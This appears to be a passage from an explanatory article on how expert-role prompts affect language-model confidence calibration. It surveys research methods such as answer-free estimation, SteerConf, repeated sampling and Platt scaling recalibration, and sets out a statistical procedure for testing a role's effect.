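None of these comparisons tested a language model, so they bear on expert roles only by analogy. A role such as "You are a world-class diagnostician" is an instruction to act like a senior expert considering a case. If the model responds with a fluent, holistic verdict, it imitates the part of expertise that did worst in these tests. The rules won by treating every case alike and using known frequencies, while good human experts learned from feedback. A job title does not supply consistency, known frequencies or feedback. In the forecasting experiment, prompts with a request for base rates also scored somewhat better than the superforecaster role, though the evidence that they helped was mixed.

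A role could instead lead the model to do what experts do well and look for the right facts, as the doctors did when they examined biopsies. Unlike "world-class", the roles that helped most in earlier tests gave the model some idea of where to look by naming a precise specialty, such as elastic collisions.

The analogy is also weak because a language model is itself a statistical system. It doesn't get tired or bored, and its developers have fitted its weights to far more data than any clinician sees. But unlike a fixed rule in Meehl's sense, it can give different answers when the prompt is reworded or run again. The old studies can't show whether an expert role would reduce or increase this inconsistency.

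Most of these studies also didn't measure calibration. They relied heavily on correlations, which don't change if every prediction moves proportionally further from the average. So a correlation, like AUROC, can't show whether the experts or the rules were overconfident.

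## How can confidence be kept honest when a role is wanted?

Users may want an expert role for its tone, technical depth or format, even if it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Researchers have found several ways to improve a model's calibration without retraining it. A user can ask for the confidence separately from the answer, present the answer as someone else's, vary the instructions, repeat the question or adjust the confidence estimates afterward. Researchers appear to have combined only the first of these with an expert role, and the role still shifted the estimates.

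### Estimating confidence without answering

For their expert and layman experiment, Xu and colleagues used answer-free confidence estimation, a method they had developed. The model estimates its score on ten questions in one request and answers them in another. The researchers suspected that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so it states its usual confidence regardless of how hard the question is.

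They compared it with a plain prompt, where the model answered one question and rated its confidence, and with a quiz prompt, where it answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over nine sets of science questions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Quiz prompt | Answer-free | Cut from plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 | 43% |
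| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 | 46% |

The paper reports a 58.4% cut for GPT-4o, but that figure is Claude's. The researchers seem to have swapped the two models' averages, so the table uses averages recalculated from the results for each subject.

The quiz prompt is the fairer comparison because it also produces one estimate for every ten questions. The quiz prompt accounts for about half of GPT-4o's improvement. For Claude and Llama, leaving out the answers accounted for most or all of the difference.

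The method can make a model underconfident on easy questions. On college biology, where Llama and Claude answered about 90% of questions correctly, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude. The extra request takes little compute, but the estimate applies to the whole batch rather than to each answer.

Asking for the estimate and the answers separately didn't remove the influence of a role in the expert and layman experiment, though the model there was estimating an expert's score rather than its own. A user could instead assign the role only when asking for the answers. The estimate would then describe the model without the role, which is reasonable if the role doesn't change the model's accuracy.

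### Presenting the answer as someone else's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They placed the four options of an MMLU question, one at a time, in either the model's own reply or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The table shows how much confidence and ECE rose when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

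| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence (points) | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 0.261 |

The paper reports up to 26% more confidence in a model's own answers and up to 26% better calibration from the change. Both headline figures come from the last row and are percentage points. The difference in confidence varied widely between models: when they gave percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

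The model would not have chosen most of these "own" answers, since it could have chosen only one of the four options. But the bias also appeared on questions without options, where it averaged 7.5 to 19.6 points, and in GPT-5.2, where it was 7.6 to 22.2 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it averaged 8.0 to 10.9 points across the six open-weight models.

Moving the answer into the user's message reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. A model's confidence in four competing options should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were the model's own, depending on how it gave its confidence, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message. The change lowered confidence in both right and wrong answers, so it could worsen the calibration of a model that was already underconfident.

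This method takes one more request per answer. None of the prompts included an expert role, but the role is easy to leave out of a second request. The user can paste the question and answer into a new conversation and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The answer's expert tone might still affect the rating. It's also better not to attribute the answer to an expert, because some models accept experts' false claims.

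Asking a model to look for mistakes can also help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated whether a finished coding task had succeeded. Telling them to search for bugs first lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The search raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Asking cautiously and confidently

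*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asked models each question five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. The very cautious prompt told the model to give low confidence to almost all its answers, and the very confident prompt told it to do the opposite. None of the five prompts assigned an expert role.

SteerConf combines the five replies by multiplying three numbers:

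$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{answer}} \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the five replies, and $\kappa_{\text{answer}}$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose a model states 60%, 75%, 90%, 90% and 95% confidence in its five replies, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 82%, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and the combined confidence is $0.82 \times 0.8 \times 0.86$, or about 57%. If all five answers had agreed, the combined confidence would have been about 71%.

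With GPT-4, SteerConf lowered the average ECE over seven sets of questions from 0.233 to 0.162. When the model reasoned step by step, SteerConf lowered ECE from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. Step-by-step reasoning alone improved GPT-4's calibration more than SteerConf alone did, but the two worked best together.

The last two factors in the formula can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence is never higher than the average of the five. This helps overconfident models but can hurt others. ECE rose on some question sets, for example from 0.061 to 0.093 for GPT-4 on business ethics with step-by-step reasoning.

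The method takes five requests per question. Its rule for choosing the final answer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%, while choosing the most common answer raised it to 66.8% with almost the same ECE, so a user would usually do better with the most common answer.

The very cautious instruction lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the question set, while the very confident one changed it by −0.7 to +5.4 points. An expert role may raise confidence even less than the very confident instruction did, at least in a model whose stated confidence is already high.

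### Repeating the question

Agreement among repeated answers is another measure of confidence, and it works better when combined with the model's stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They averaged the share of runs that gave the most common answer and the mean stated confidence in that answer.

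If two runs give the same answer with 90% and 80% confidence, their agreement is 100% and their mean confidence is 85%, so the combined figure is the average of the two, 92.5%. If they give different answers, agreement is 50%, and choosing the answer with 90% confidence gives a combined figure of 70%, the average of 50% and 90%.

In mathematics, stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of 0.713. Combining stated confidence with agreement between two runs raised it to 0.842, higher than eight runs achieved with stated confidence alone (0.814) or agreement alone (0.794). The two-run combination also beat eight runs of either measure in the other sciences and the humanities, though by less.

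These results concern discrimination, not calibration. A combined figure of 92.5% doesn't mean the answer has a 92.5% chance of being right, so a user who needs a probability still has to check or correct the figure. Each extra run also takes as much compute as the first, which adds up for models that reason at length.

Asking a question repeatedly may give little protection against a role that pushes every run toward the same answer. If an emergency physician role makes a model choose emergency care ten times out of ten, the runs will agree even when the choice is wrong. Basil and colleagues repeated every question 25 times with expert roles, but used the repeats to measure accuracy, not confidence. Including some runs without the role and checking whether the answers still agree could expose this effect.

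### Correcting the numbers afterward

A user who has questions with known answers can measure a model's overconfidence and correct for it. This is called recalibration. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each stated confidence $c$ into a corrected one:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 80% confidence on 100 of them and gets 60 right. It states 95% on the other 100 and gets 75 right. The best fit is $a = 0.445$ and $b = -0.211$, which turns 80% into 60% and 95% into 75%. When the model later states 90% on a new question, the corrected confidence is 68%.

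Suppose an expert role leaves the answers unchanged but raises the stated confidences from 80% to 85% and from 95% to 97%. The old correction turns these into 64% and 79%, about 4 points too high in both groups, since the model is still right 60% and 75% of the time. The role added only 2 points in the second group, but the correction doubled that rise because it stretches small differences near 100%. Refitting $a$ and $b$ to answers given with the role would correct this.

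Recalibration can work very well on questions like those used to fit it. When Zhao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to half of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidences on PopQA and tested it on the other half, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008. But recalibration of this kind doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted slope $a$ was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the corrected confidences stayed in the same order and the AUROC couldn't change.

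Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that as few as 50 marked answers could substantially improve token-probability confidence on math problems. But the corrections didn't always transfer to other problems or models. For Llama-3.1-8B, a flexible correction fitted on easier problems lowered ECE on harder ones by 0.209, but one fitted on the harder problems raised ECE on the easier ones by 0.189. A correction fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's ECE on the easier problems by 0.458.

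The researchers changed the model or the questions but not the role. Adding a role is a smaller change than switching models, so the damage might be smaller too. Still, it is safest to fit the correction with the exact prompt people will use and to refit it whenever the prompt or model changes.

### A test for one model and one role

Anyone with a set of questions with known answers can test how a role affects a model's calibration. The questions should resemble those the model will face in use, with a similar mix of easy and hard. The model answers each question with and without the role, in separate conversations, and ideally also with an irrelevant sentence in place of the role. The request for confidence stays the same throughout.

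The user then compares accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and Brier score between the conditions. All four are necessary because any one can be misleading on its own. In Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, models were told to avoid phrases associated with high confidence. One model's accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, even though its ECE improved from 0.245 to 0.079.

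The number of questions depends on how much the role's effect varies from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,s^2}{d^2}$$

questions, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the change across questions. The table applies this to a change of 5 percentage points.

| Measure | Assumed variation | Questions needed |
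|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Standard deviation of 10 points | 32 |
| Mean confidence | Standard deviation of 20 points | 126 |
| Accuracy | 10% of answers switch between right and wrong | About 310 |
| Accuracy | 20% of answers switch | About 620 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10% of answers switch, and confidence varies by 10 points | About 350 |

A few dozen questions may therefore be enough to detect a change in confidence, but checking whether accuracy changed to match takes several hundred. Running 50 questions first gives a rough value for $s$, and running the baseline twice shows how many answers switch without any role.

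ECE needs at least as many questions, because chance keeps it above zero in a small sample even when a model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 answers, spread evenly over five bins and about 70% correct, such a model would have an ECE of around 0.08. To judge a difference in ECE, the user can draw questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. Each draw must include the question's answers both with and without the role. Recalculating the difference for 1,000 such samples shows how much it varies by chance.

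A change in the Brier score can be even harder to detect. For a model with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, a 5-point rise in confidence adds 0.0125 to the score. Detecting that increase takes about 110 questions if the role raises every confidence equally and changes no answers, but about 2,200 if 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way.

The user can avoid most of this noise by saving the baseline answers and having the model rate its confidence in them with and without the role. Since the answers are the same, any difference must come from the ratings. This measures the effect on confidence with far fewer questions, but it doesn't replace the full test, because a role might also change the answers.

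If the role raises confidence without changing accuracy, the user can keep the role, fit a confidence correction on half of the answers given with it, and test the correction on the other half.
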